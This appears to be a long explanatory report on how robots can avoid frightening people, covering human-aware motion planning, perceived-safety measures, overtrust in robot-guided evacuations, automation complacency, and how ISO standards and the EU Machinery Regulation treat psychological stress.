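The weight is how many seconds of delay the designer will accept to remove one point of discomfort. With a weight of 0.5, the robot passes close to the person. With a weight of 1, it takes the small detour and arrives 2 seconds later, and with a weight of 3, it takes the wide detour and arrives 6 seconds later. Experiments can help predict the discomfort, but they can't determine the weight, because that depends on how much a person's discomfort matters compared with the robot's time.

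Yoon, Widdowson and colleagues (2019), in *A Path Planning Framework for a Flying Robot in Close Proximity*, built a drone planner of this kind. They first had 56 people sit at a street junction in virtual reality while drones flew past at a height of 1.6 metres. From the participants' skin conductance, the team fitted a formula that predicts arousal from the drone's position, velocity, distance and closing speed. The cost of a flight is then:

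J = T + γ · ∫ max(0, f − b)² dt

Here f is the predicted arousal at each moment, b is a threshold below which the planner ignores arousal, and γ is the weight. The integral adds up the discomfort over the flight. Because of the square, strong reactions count much more than mild ones. If the threshold is 2, an arousal of 3 adds 1 per second to the integral and an arousal of 5 adds 9. The planner will therefore choose a flight that mildly unsettles someone for eight seconds over an equally long one that alarms them for one second. This weighting is sensible for preventing a fright, but less suitable for a worker who is mildly stressed all day.

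When Yoon and colleagues lowered the threshold, the planned flights stayed further from the person, as intended. But they computed these flights without testing them on anyone, so we don't know whether people would have been calmer.

### Do detours slow the work down?

The best-known evidence that a robot can keep its distance without slowing the work comes from an experiment by Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*. Participants did a shared task with a robot that took the person into account when planning its motion, and with one that simply took the shortest path. These were the results for the adaptive robot compared with the other one:

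| Measure | Difference with the adaptive robot |
|---|---|
| Time to complete the task | 5.57% faster |
| Person and robot moving at the same time | 19.9% more |
| Person's idle time | 2.96% less |
| Robot's idle time | 17.3% less |
| Distance between person and robot | 15.1% greater |

Participants also reported feeling safer and more comfortable with the adaptive robot, and more satisfied with it as a teammate. Making people more comfortable didn't slow the work, probably because a robot on the shortest path often gets in the person's way, and then one of them has to wait.

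The gain in speed was small, about half a minute on a ten-minute job, and the comparison was with a robot that ignores people, which is easy to improve on. It is unclear whether people felt safer because the robot kept further away or because they and the robot got in each other's way less. The comfort results come from questionnaires, so they don't show whether bodily stress fell too.

A later study supports the finding about time. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) tested a planner that predicts how much a robot will have to slow down near a person. In numerical trials with a person who stayed in one place, its paths were 30% longer than the shortest ones on average but took 19% less time. When the person's position varied, the paths were 32% longer and took 10% less time.

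Giving people a better experience with a robot can reduce the team's performance. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Building Adaptive Robotic Collaborators* describes an experiment on handing objects between a person and a robot. People had a better experience when the robot reacted to them than when it acted proactively, but the team performed worst with the reactive method. A third, adaptive method kept the better experience with a smaller loss in performance.

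A detour can save time only if there is free space and the person would otherwise be in the way. In a narrow corridor, the robot may have to either pass close to someone or wait.

### Adjusting to each person

A planner fitted to the average person will choose the wrong path for some people. In the hall example, with a weight of 0.5, the robot passes close to the person. But suppose that person is 1.73 times as sensitive as average, like the most sensitive volunteer in the skin conductance experiment by Liu and colleagues. The true cost of passing close is then 8 + 0.5 × 8.65 = 12.3, and the true cost of the small detour is 10 + 0.5 × 3.46 = 11.7, so the robot should have taken the detour even with the designer's weight.

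Van Waveren, Rudling and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing perceived safety in motion planning for human-drone interaction*, adjusted a drone's motion to each person's ratings. They used a control barrier function, a rule that changes a planned movement when it would otherwise break a safety limit. Their limits were the drone's minimum distance from the person and how hard it could brake. For a drone flying straight at someone, a simple rule of this kind is:

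v² ≤ 2a · (d − m)

Here v is the drone's speed, a is the hardest braking allowed, d is its distance from the person and m is the minimum distance. If the drone is 3 metres away, has to stay 1 metre away and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it can fly at up to 2 metres per second. If it can brake at a quarter of that rate, its top speed at that distance is 1 metre per second. Someone who dislikes hard braking therefore gets a drone that slows down earlier.

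*Adapting to Perceived Safety within Human-Drone Interaction* (Rudling, 2022), a master's thesis by one of the team, explains how ratings can set these limits. Rudling used a statistical method called a Gaussian process to estimate from participants' judgements which flights felt safe, and adjusted the distance and braking limits to match. Participants preferred their personalised flights to two general ones. The 2023 study, which tested only 15 people, also found that adjusting the drone to individuals improved perceived safety. Like models fitted to one person's bodily signals, this method is impractical for passersby.

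### A safety index with a personal setting

*Integrating Perceptions*, from 2025, adds perceived safety to a physical safety measure. Its index runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe):

S = [(d − s · v² / 2A − m) / (M − m)]^ρ

Here d is the distance between the person and the robot, v is the speed at which that distance is changing, and A is the robot's maximum deceleration. The term v² / 2A is the robot's stopping distance, and s is +1 when the two are getting closer and −1 when they are moving apart. The distances m and M come from Hall's zones, for example 0.46 and 3.7 metres. The formula sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

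The exponent ρ is the personal setting. Suppose a robot is 2 metres away, approaching at 0.75 metres per second and able to brake at 1 metre per second squared. The part in brackets is then about 0.39. The index is 0.39 if ρ is 1, and 0.76 if ρ is 0.29. A low ρ describes someone who feels fairly safe even with the robot close.

The team estimated ρ for 61 people with an average age of 20 in a simulated medical evacuation. Of these, 31 played casualties whom the robot came to carry away, and 30 were bystanders along its route. Each person took part in six runs, two at each of three speeds from 0.3 to 0.75 metres per second. Afterwards, the team chose the value of ρ that best matched each person's safety ratings. The averages were:

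| | Bystanders | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| General safety rating (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 4.23 |
| Personal setting ρ | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Fitted safety index (0 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The casualties felt less safe than the bystanders, yet their low ρ suggests that they tolerated closeness better. Both could be true, because the robot had to come right up to the casualties. They may still have felt safer than the distance alone would predict.

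Casualties' own safety ratings rose from 3.58 out of 5 in the first trial to 4.11 in the second, which suggests habituation. The paper instead concludes that they felt less safe with repetition, because their average index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. The ratings are more direct evidence of how people felt. If the team used the same ρ for both trials, as its description suggests, the index could fall only because the recorded distances or speeds changed.

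The team kept ρ at 1 during the experiment and fitted each person's value later, so the robot never used the personal settings. Another experiment would have to test whether people feel safer when the robot uses their own ρ.

### Responding to the person's body

A controller could also measure people's reactions while the robot moves, so that nobody has to fill in a rating. The robot arm in *PRO-MIND* does this in several steps:

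1. A camera estimates whether the worker is paying attention to the arm and how much mental effort they are making.
2. The controller enlarges two safety zones around the worker if they are distracted or their mental effort rises.
3. The arm's path bends to stay out of the outer zone, and the arm stops if it enters the inner one.
4. A heart sensor and the camera look for signs of stress, namely changes in heart-rate variability and frantic movements.
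5. The controller uses this estimate of stress to choose between faster and smoother movements.

Lagomarsino and colleagues tested the system in two realistic manual tasks and report that it limited workers' stress and workload while improving productivity. They added the camera because an earlier version, which relied on heart-rate variability alone, was slow to detect stress. But a worker may also move frantically because they are behind schedule.

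In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots*, Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues (2024) found that heart-rate variability responds too slowly for immediate control of a robot. In a pilot test with an Apple Watch, people hyperventilated to imitate stress, and the signal took one to two minutes to settle afterwards. A robot arm can make many movements in that time, so it could still be responding to a fright that was over.

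The team therefore built an arm that adapts to the worker's distance, and measured pupil size only to evaluate it. People felt safer and more comfortable with this arm than with a non-adaptive one, and their pupil size indicated less mental effort. This supports adapting to distance, but doesn't show that controlling a robot from bodily signals works.

Skin conductance reacts faster, but it can also respond to things other than the robot. Yoon and colleagues recorded a spike in arousal when the drone was more than 60 metres away and practically invisible, so something else had probably caught the person's attention. Their model therefore estimates when people are attending to the drone and gives those moments more weight. A robot that reacted to every spike would sometimes slow down or change course for no reason the person could see.

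These sensors also collect information that workers may not want an employer to have. Hostettler and colleagues cite a study of 200 Italian companies in which 68% wanted to monitor workers' interactions with machines. A company could take stress readings meant for a robot and use them to decide who is fit for a job. The team also tried to estimate people's experience with robots by having a language model score their LinkedIn profiles. They gave up because experienced and inexperienced people got similar scores, but a better model might make this practical.

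On a street, the problem is worse because passersby have no chance to agree to the monitoring. If measuring distance gives most of the benefit, as it may have for Hostettler's team, it is hard to justify recording people's heartbeats or faces as well.

### Robots that stop or swerve too often

A robot whose motion planner puts a very high weight on avoiding discomfort may keep stopping whenever people are near. On a busy pavement it could block the way, and someone in a wheelchair might be unable to get round it. It may not reassure people either, since Neggers and colleagues found that people with enough room can be less comfortable with a very slow robot than with a faster one. Lagomarsino and colleagues also warn that too much caution can frustrate workers.

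Constant replanning can make a robot harder to predict. Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that a worker may feel anxious when a robot changes its path and approaches, because the worker doesn't know where it will go. If a robot changes course each time someone shifts their weight, the replanning could cause some of the anxiety it is meant to prevent. Designers can add a penalty for leaving the usual path, so that small changes in the person's position no longer alter the robot's route. The robot will then sometimes pass closer to people than it needs to, but they will have a better idea of where it is going.

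## Can removing people's fear of robots put them in danger?

A motion planner that keeps people calm also takes away one of their reasons to watch the robot. If the robot can still hurt them, that may be a bad trade. The argument has four steps:

1. Fear makes people watch a robot and keep their distance from it.
2. Smooth motion and a friendly appearance make the robot less frightening, but it is still as heavy, as strong and as likely to fail.
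3. People who are no longer afraid come closer and watch it less.
4. When the robot does fail, which is rare, it injures more of them than it would have if they had stayed wary.

This argument applies only to changes that reduce fear without reducing the hazard, such as a friendly face, a softer sound or a gentler start towards the same top speed. It doesn't apply to slowing a robot arm down, which makes the arm less frightening and also makes a collision less severe.

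### Does fear keep people watchful?

People expect fear and watchfulness to go together. In the first experiment by Molan and colleagues, answers about feeling nervous or scared correlated at 0.75 with answers about being alert, vigilant and cautious. But the participants were imagining themselves in a video, so the correlation shows only how they thought they would react.

Some evidence from real behaviour supports this. Pedestrians in Lausanne left more room around a robot when it moved faster. In the 2023 experiment on beginners' comfort, people who had shared a workspace with a robot arm for half an hour spent more time moving while the arm was moving. That is good for productivity, but it probably also put their hands in the arm's way more often.

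People don't watch a robot arm all the time anyway. *Gaze detection as a social cue to initiate natural human-robot collaboration* reports that people doing assembly work looked at the arm mostly during a joint step or just before one. They also looked up when it made an error or paused unexpectedly. That is soon enough for a pause but may be too late for a sudden movement, because an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 25 centimetres in half a second.

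A friendly or humanlike appearance can increase trust without making the robot any safer. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites earlier findings that politeness, humanlike faces and speech tend to make operators trust a robot more. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, warn that a lifelike form leads people to expect more intelligence than the machine has. This can be dangerous because a robot that walks on two legs can fall on someone standing next to it. The average humanoid in their survey is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, and nearly all have a hard outer surface.

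People can also come to feel safe around a robot that makes mistakes. In a small trial described in *Deployment and Evaluation of a Flexible Human-Robot Collaboration Model* (2020), volunteers who were new to robots were more easily intimidated beforehand, but eight of nine felt safe with the robot afterwards. During the trials, the robot failed to pick up a part properly four times and dropped one once. None of these faults was dangerous, so feeling safe may have been reasonable.

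*Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of friendly design. In two laboratory studies, people had to predict where an industrial robot arm would move while it displayed eyes, arrows or nothing. When the eyes were reliable, people looked at the target sooner and predicted the movement faster. When the eyes or arrows pointed the wrong way, people were temporarily slower to look at the real target and to respond. A friendly feature can therefore improve attention, but it can also slow people's responses when the robot does something unexpected.

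Neither study measured fear. Researchers could test the question better by letting people get used to a robot arm, giving half of them a friendlier version, and then having the arm make one harmless but unexpected movement. They could compare how close each group was to the arm, where people were looking and how fast they reacted. Apparently no one has done this experiment.

### Following a robot that has already failed

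The best-known evidence that people can trust a robot too much comes from a fake fire at Georgia Tech. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it make mistakes.

The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The volunteers, mostly students, didn't know the purpose of the study. They followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and for some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

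The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot lit up in red, pointing them to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through was in the other direction and had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier. Because 13 is a small sample, the true proportion of people who would follow the robot after seeing it guide badly could plausibly be as low as 75%, but that would still be high.

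The team also tried more serious failures on other volunteers. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit. Since all 26 in the main experiment followed, 11 of the other 16 must have done so. According to GTRI, people questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

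The same group got a very different result online. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people had to escape a virtual maze and chose before each of two rounds whether to use a robot guide. Reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed badly, and people who had lost trust mostly stopped using it.

The online participants were under time pressure too, so time pressure alone can't explain the difference. But they had to make a deliberate choice about the robot before each round, while the people in the hallway came across it pointing the way through smoke. People may judge a robot more critically when someone asks them to decide.

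People may also not notice that a robot has failed. In pilot tests for the maze study, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes.

### What later evacuation experiments add

A larger follow-up at Pennsylvania State University also found that most people follow a robot during an evacuation. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning and had a robot offer to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. They tested 112 people and report that 95.28% followed. That percentage matches 101 out of 106 but no whole number out of 112, so it probably leaves a few people out.

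The share of people who followed the robot varied between conditions. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) analysed one condition, in which 2 of 14 people didn't follow it. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, a preregistered virtual-reality version, found exit choices close to those in the physical building.

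These experiments are weaker evidence of overtrust than the 2016 experiment. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) defines overtrust as underestimating the harm that could come from following a robot's advice, the chance that the advice is wrong, or both. When a robot has no record of mistakes and leads people to a real exit, those who follow it aren't clearly underestimating either.

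Holbrook and colleagues designed a stricter test, a virtual shooting in which the robot makes two obvious navigation errors, then tries to lead people towards the gunman and away from exits that others are using. The researchers tell participants beforehand that they can leave the robot at any time, so that those who follow it aren't just obeying the rules of the experiment. The paper describes the method but doesn't report how many people followed the robot.

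*Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) notes that in the same research group's earlier simulations, people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions.

The 2016 result could also have more ordinary explanations. The researchers thought the volunteers might have sensed that they were in no real danger, been polite, or believed they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment (The Christian Science Monitor, *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*). Alan Wagner, who worked on the study, later wrote that researchers can't assume laboratory results will carry over to a real emergency (Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*).

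The experiment is only a loose analogy for fear of robots. The volunteers were deciding whether to believe a robot's directions, not how close to stand to a machine that could hit them. If they were afraid, it was probably of the fire, and the experiment didn't test whether making the robot less frightening would change their behavior. It does support the narrower point that seeing a robot fail doesn't reliably make people cautious with it a few minutes later.

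### Automation complacency

Pilots and plant operators have a related problem: complacency about automatic systems that nearly always work. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists three conditions that most definitions of complacency share: a person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and as a result misses a failure or responds too late.

Complacency is more likely when a system is very reliable, and it affects experts as well as beginners. Research cited in the paper also found that people who trusted a system more tended to monitor it less effectively. In another study, people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but they still did worse than people who performed the task by hand.

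A worker beside a robot arm could stop paying attention to it because it so rarely goes wrong. Suppose the arm makes 1,000 movements per shift and one in 100,000 is faulty. A worker watching for faults would see one about once in 100 shifts. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, a review of research on working near robots, notes that performance often declines in long, monotonous tasks and in tasks where errors are rare, because people stop paying attention.

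Watching less isn't always a mistake, though. Complacency is defined as checking less often than one should, and an occasional glance may be enough for an arm that hardly ever fails. A worker who was never afraid can also stop watching out of boredom, so keeping the robot frightening wouldn't necessarily prevent complacency.

### Risk compensation

Risk compensation is broader than complacency, which is about monitoring. It means that people take more risks when they feel better protected. A driver wearing a seat belt, for example, might drive a little faster and lose some of the belt's benefit.

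Researchers disagree about how much of a safety measure's benefit people lose by taking more risks. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths overall, because drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further and proposed that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. If he were right, protective equipment would achieve almost nothing unless it also changed the target. But in 2003, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that American seat belt laws did reduce deaths, and found no significant evidence that drivers compensated. Most plausibly, people compensate in some situations, but this usually cancels only part of the benefit.

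A seat belt physically protects a driver, so one who compensates by driving slightly less carefully is still safer than before. If people stand closer to a robot because it looks friendly, its appearance gives them no physical protection to offset the added risk. Even standing slightly closer could therefore leave them less safe, unless being calmer protects them in some other way.

### Why fear is poor protection

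Being calmer probably does protect people in other ways. A startled person can jerk a hand into a tool. In Koppold's experiment, people under threat responded faster but less accurately. Fear also draws attention to the threat and away from everything else, so a worker anxiously watching the robot may miss a forklift behind them. In Bortot and colleagues' experiment, people did their own tasks worse when the robot arm moved unpredictably.

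The evacuation results could even support this view. Wagner writes that fight-or-flight reactions can debilitate people and impair their judgement, and that people in an emergency tend to react to a robot without considering how well it performs. If so, the smoke may have made the volunteers less critical of a bad guide. But nobody compared frightened and calm people in the same hallway, so this is only a possible reading.

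Fear is also unreliable because it usually fades as people get used to a robot, while the robot stays just as dangerous. A factory that relied on fear would protect its longest-serving workers the least. Fear also didn't protect the child whom the robot kicked in Xiangyang.

Keeping a robot frightening can also drive people away from help they need. Molan and colleagues give the example of a home robot that cuts up food for an older person. If it moves too quickly while holding a knife, the person may refuse its help or live with constant stress. They should keep their hands away from the knife, but they can do that without being afraid.

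People can be watchful without being frightened, a distinction the vigilance argument tends to lack. An experienced carpenter pays close attention to a saw but usually isn't scared of it. A correlation of 0.75 between watchfulness and fear is compatible with many people being both alert and calm. The danger arises when a design removes the fear without giving people another reason to pay attention.

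### A worked example with invented numbers

A less frightening robot could cause more or fewer injuries, depending on how often people flinch, how often the robot fails, and how much less people watch it. Nobody has measured all of these for any robot, so **every number in this example is invented**.

Suppose a robot arm approaches workers one million times. If its design is alarming and flinches cause one injury per 500,000 approaches, as in the earlier invented example, there would be 2 injuries. A calmer design that prevents three quarters of the flinches would reduce this to 0.5 injuries.

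The arm also fails dangerously 10 times per million approaches, whichever design it has. Wary workers fail to get clear 20% of the time, and relaxed workers 30%. Half of those who don't get clear are injured. The expected injuries per million approaches are:

| Cause of injury | Alarming robot | Calmer robot |
|---|---|---|
| Flinches | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Robot failures | 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
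| Total | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The calmer robot prevents 1.5 injuries from flinches and adds 0.5 from failures, so it is the safer one. To find the break-even point, let F be the number of dangerous failures per million approaches. The added injuries equal the prevented ones when:

F × (0.3 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 1.5

This gives F = 30, so the alarming design is safer if the arm fails more than 30 times per million approaches. At 10 failures per million, the calmer robot would lose its advantage only if relaxed workers failed to get clear 50% of the time instead of 30%.

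The result depends heavily on how bad the injuries from rare failures are. So far the example counts every injury equally, but being hit by a failing robot is probably worse than most injuries from a flinch. If it is five times as bad, the break-even point falls from 30 failures per million to 6. At 10 failures, the calmer robot would do more harm overall (0.5 + 5 × 1.5 = 8, against 2 + 5 × 1 = 7).

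The two columns would also become more alike over time. As workers got used to the alarming robot, they would flinch less and watch it less, so the extra harm and the extra protection would both shrink.

### Making a robot less dangerous as well as less frightening

The best remedy is to reduce the hazard before reducing the fear. In the example, cutting the calmer robot's failures from 10 to 2 per million would lower its total from 2.0 injuries to 0.8, while making workers as watchful as before would lower it only to 1.5. Complacency couldn't cancel the improvement, because even if no worker ever got clear of the more reliable robot, the total would be 1.5, still below 2.0. Engineers can also make the failures less harmful, with a lighter arm or a softer cover.

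Once the hazard is as low as it can reasonably be, designers can match the robot's appearance to what it can do. A robot that can't understand speech shouldn't look as if it is listening, and one that might fall over shouldn't look huggable to a child. What a robot says after a mistake should also match what it can do. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), an apology or a promise could restore people's trust in a robot if it came when the robot asked them to trust it again, even though neither made the robot more reliable.

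Warnings should be kept for real danger. If a robot arm beeps before every movement, people soon stop noticing and may ignore the one beep that matters. The 2016 experiment suggests that timing is also important, since errors during the emergency made people doubt the robot, while earlier errors made little difference. Robinette told R&D World that robots need to be able to tell people when not to trust them. That would help with faults the robot can detect, but a robot that has misjudged where a person is standing won't detect that a warning is needed.

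Workers can also learn how their robot fails and what to do when it does. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which complacency was more likely when people got no explanation of the system's behaviour. But *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people were more likely to follow a robot that explained itself, even if the explanation told them nothing useful. Training that only reassures workers could therefore make them overtrust the robot more. It would be better to show them the robot's arm dropping a part or starting without warning, and have them practise stepping back and stopping it.

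Experience with a robot may not be enough to make people aware of what is going on around them. *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* tested this awareness in 15 people who worked with collaborative arms, and 5 had trouble with the most basic level, noticing the key elements of the situation.

Nobody can train pedestrians or hospital visitors, who may meet a robot once and never know how it fails. Nearly all their protection has to come from the robot's design and from its operator, who can at least keep a heavy humanoid too far away to land on anyone if it falls.

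## What do safety standards and the law require?

Most robot safety rules are meant to stop robots from hitting people. A few also mention stress, but whether those cover a fright depends on how they define harm and on whether the frightened person was working with the robot or was only nearby.

### What counts as harm?

The main safety standards for machines come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Its general machine safety standard, ISO 12100, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health". A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, defines hazard and risk in nearly the same way.

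A fright without contact isn't a physical injury, so to be a harm it would have to count as damage to health. An illness caused by a fright or prolonged stress clearly counts. It is less clear whether stress counts before anyone falls ill. ISO 12100 suggests it does, because its examples of ergonomic hazards include stress and discomfort as possible consequences, alongside muscle and joint disorders.

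Even if stress counts, a manufacturer still has to estimate the risk. An engineer can look up accident records for crushed fingers, but nobody knows how often a fright or months of stress beside a robot lead to injury or illness. The regulation requires EU countries to report accidents, damage to health and serious "close calls" for certain kinds of machinery. These figures would probably not include a robot that frightens someone without nearly hitting them.

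### Pain limits for robot arms

The best-known limits for robot arms that work beside people come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. ISO added it to ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) summarises the rule as requiring the robot either to avoid hitting people or to keep the force and pressure of a collision below limits for each region of the body.

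ISO based these limits largely on pain, and pressure usually starts to hurt well before it injures anyone. The specification therefore protects workers from unpleasant contact with a robot even when it does no lasting damage, but it sets no such limit for an equally unpleasant fright.

One reason may be that pain is easier to test. A researcher can press on someone's arm and ask when it hurts. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits, describes newer experiments that separate the point where pain starts from the most pain people will tolerate, and give statistical thresholds instead of single values. Researchers could in principle do the same for startle, and the Expectable Motion Unit is a step toward this. But startle fades with repetition and depends on what people expect, so a fixed table of limits would be harder to defend.

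ISO/TS 15066 also includes a formula that turns a force limit into a speed limit:

v = F / √(k · μ)

F is the highest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the mass of the body part with the moving mass of the robot (1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂). For a brief blow to the chest, the 2016 values are a force of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a body mass of 40 kilograms. If the arm's moving mass is 10 kilograms, μ is 8 kilograms and the speed limit is 280 / √(25,000 × 8) = 0.63 metres per second. The arm must also stay within the pressure limit, which allows more speed when the contact area is larger.

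An arm could therefore hit a worker's chest at 0.63 metres per second without exceeding the force limit. That is faster than the 0.5 metres per second that Arai and colleagues recommended in 2010 for an arm 2 metres away. The formula's result is the same whether or not the worker saw the arm coming.

Another method in the specification keeps a robot far enough away to stop before contact. It assumes that a person may walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. If an arm is approaching at 1 metre per second and takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, the person covers 0.64 metres in that time and the arm about 0.25. The arm therefore has to begin its stop when they are 0.89 metres apart, plus a margin for measurement errors. Until then, it can approach without slowing. Many people would find this uncomfortable, even though the arm would never touch them.

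### Service robots and mental stress

Robots that help people outside factories come under a different standard, ISO 13482. The current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servants, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It includes a section on "hazards due to stress, posture and usage". A hazard is a potential source of harm, so the standard treats stress as a possible cause of harm but leaves open whether stress is itself a harm.

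The 2014 edition also comes close to addressing startle. It requires manufacturers, when they identify hazards, to consider "normal but unexpected movement" of the robot, as well as differences in experience and physical condition among users and "other exposed persons". A robot that turns round abruptly can therefore be hazardous even if it is moving as intended, and manufacturers have to consider frail bystanders.

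The weakness is that manufacturers have to judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable for the robot's intended use. In 2014, according to the standard, there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data even on the pain and injury limits for collisions. Data on fear were much scarcer, so two careful manufacturers could easily reach different conclusions about the same robot.

ISO is now replacing this edition. The draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has a separate clause on mental stress, about a page long. But its foreword doesn't list mental stress among the main changes, which are the removal of robots that carry people, new clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts, and more detail on wearable robots. The revision may therefore change little in how the standard treats fear.

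The draft's wider scope could matter more. The 2014 edition is for robots that improve people's quality of life, a description that doesn't really fit a humanoid promoting a tutoring centre. The draft covers service robots in personal and professional use, so it would probably apply to that humanoid and to the robot receptionist in the Nanjing hospital. But it sets no requirements for robots taking part in road traffic, and it excludes toys, flying robots and robots used by the military or police.

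In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* was a final draft awaiting approval. The 2014 edition, which ISO last confirmed in 2020, was still current.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the EU, though, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Machinery Regulation sets those requirements, and two sections of its Annex III mention psychological stress.

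Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires manufacturers to eliminate the operator's discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress, or reduce them to the minimum possible. This includes avoiding a pace of work set by the machine and monitoring that needs long concentration. A manufacturer would therefore have trouble defending a robot that is safe only if workers watch it anxiously all day.

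An operator is someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. This probably includes a worker who shares a task with a robot arm, but probably not someone at the next bench whom the arm swings past all day. It certainly doesn't include a pedestrian.

Section 1.3.7 is about moving parts and doesn't mention operators. It requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous contact and "the psychological stress that may be caused by the interaction with the machinery" in ways suited to how people and machines share a space. It covers both people who interact with the machine and people who only coexist with it "without direct collaboration", such as the worker at the next bench.

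It is less clear whether a pedestrian's fright counts as stress from "interaction" with a robot. A broad reading would include anyone who shares a pavement with a robot, because they are coexisting with it. On a narrower reading, someone who hasn't noticed the robot isn't interacting with it, so their fright wouldn't count. The broad reading seems better, because the section would otherwise have little reason to mention coexistence, but no court has had to decide.

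The heading of section 1.3.7 also limits it to moving parts, so it doesn't cover fright caused by a robot's face or drooping head. Section 1.1.6 specifies how far manufacturers must reduce stress, but section 1.3.7 requires only that prevention be "adapted" to the situation, which gives an inspector little to check.

Psychological stress is not a new subject in EU machinery law. The directive of 2006, which the regulation replaces, already covered the operator's stress. These are the main differences:

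| Subject | 2006 directive | 2023 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's psychological stress | Reduce it to the minimum possible | Eliminate it or reduce it to the minimum possible |
| Machines with some autonomy | No specific rule | Where relevant, respond to people appropriately and make planned actions clear to operators |
| Stress from sharing a space with moving parts | No specific rule | Adapt its prevention to coexistence and interaction |

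The regulation lists words, gestures, facial expressions and body movement as ways for a machine to respond to people. It also requires the machine to communicate what it is going to do and why, which resembles a legal requirement for legible behaviour. Legible behaviour should help people work with robots, but the tea-making experiment suggests that it won't necessarily make them feel safer.

Belingard and Boy (2023) compare the two laws line by line in *Machinery* and describe the rules on which products each law covers as reworded but equivalent. The new duties therefore apply to much the same machines as before. They are due to take effect on 20 January 2027, and the 2006 directive governs new machines until then. The version of the regulation consolidated to 29 May 2026 includes one amendment, made by a law on goods needed in a crisis, which does not change either section on stress.

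The regulation mostly binds manufacturers, not the people who take a robot out on the street. EU countries can make their own rules to protect people while a machine is in use. Exhibitors can show a machine that doesn't comply at trade fairs and demonstrations, as long as they disclose this on a sign and take adequate measures to protect people.

### Standards for humanoids

Humanoids fit these rules poorly, and the engineering organisation IEEE set up a study group to find out what standards they need. Its report, which Prather, Keller and others published in September 2025, includes a survey with 50 responses from specialists and laypeople, and 12 interviews with non-engineers in the United States.

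Survey respondents described what a safe or trustworthy humanoid meant to them, without being prompted to consider any particular kind of safety. Most wrote about physical safety. The study group calls this a "blind spot" and wants standards writers to give psychological safety deliberate attention. People asked about a safe machine will naturally think of injuries first, so the finding is less surprising than it sounds. Emotional distress did come up in the interviews, which dealt more with daily life.

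The study group also concludes that safe motion can feel unsafe, such as when a humanoid swings a limb fast, steps suddenly or stands too close. It expects this to matter most in public, where bystanders have no training. It recommends guidelines for movements that signal what a humanoid is about to do, and risk assessments that include emotional harm from malfunctions. But a robot can frighten someone without malfunctioning, and ISO 13482's phrase about normal but unexpected movement covers that case better.

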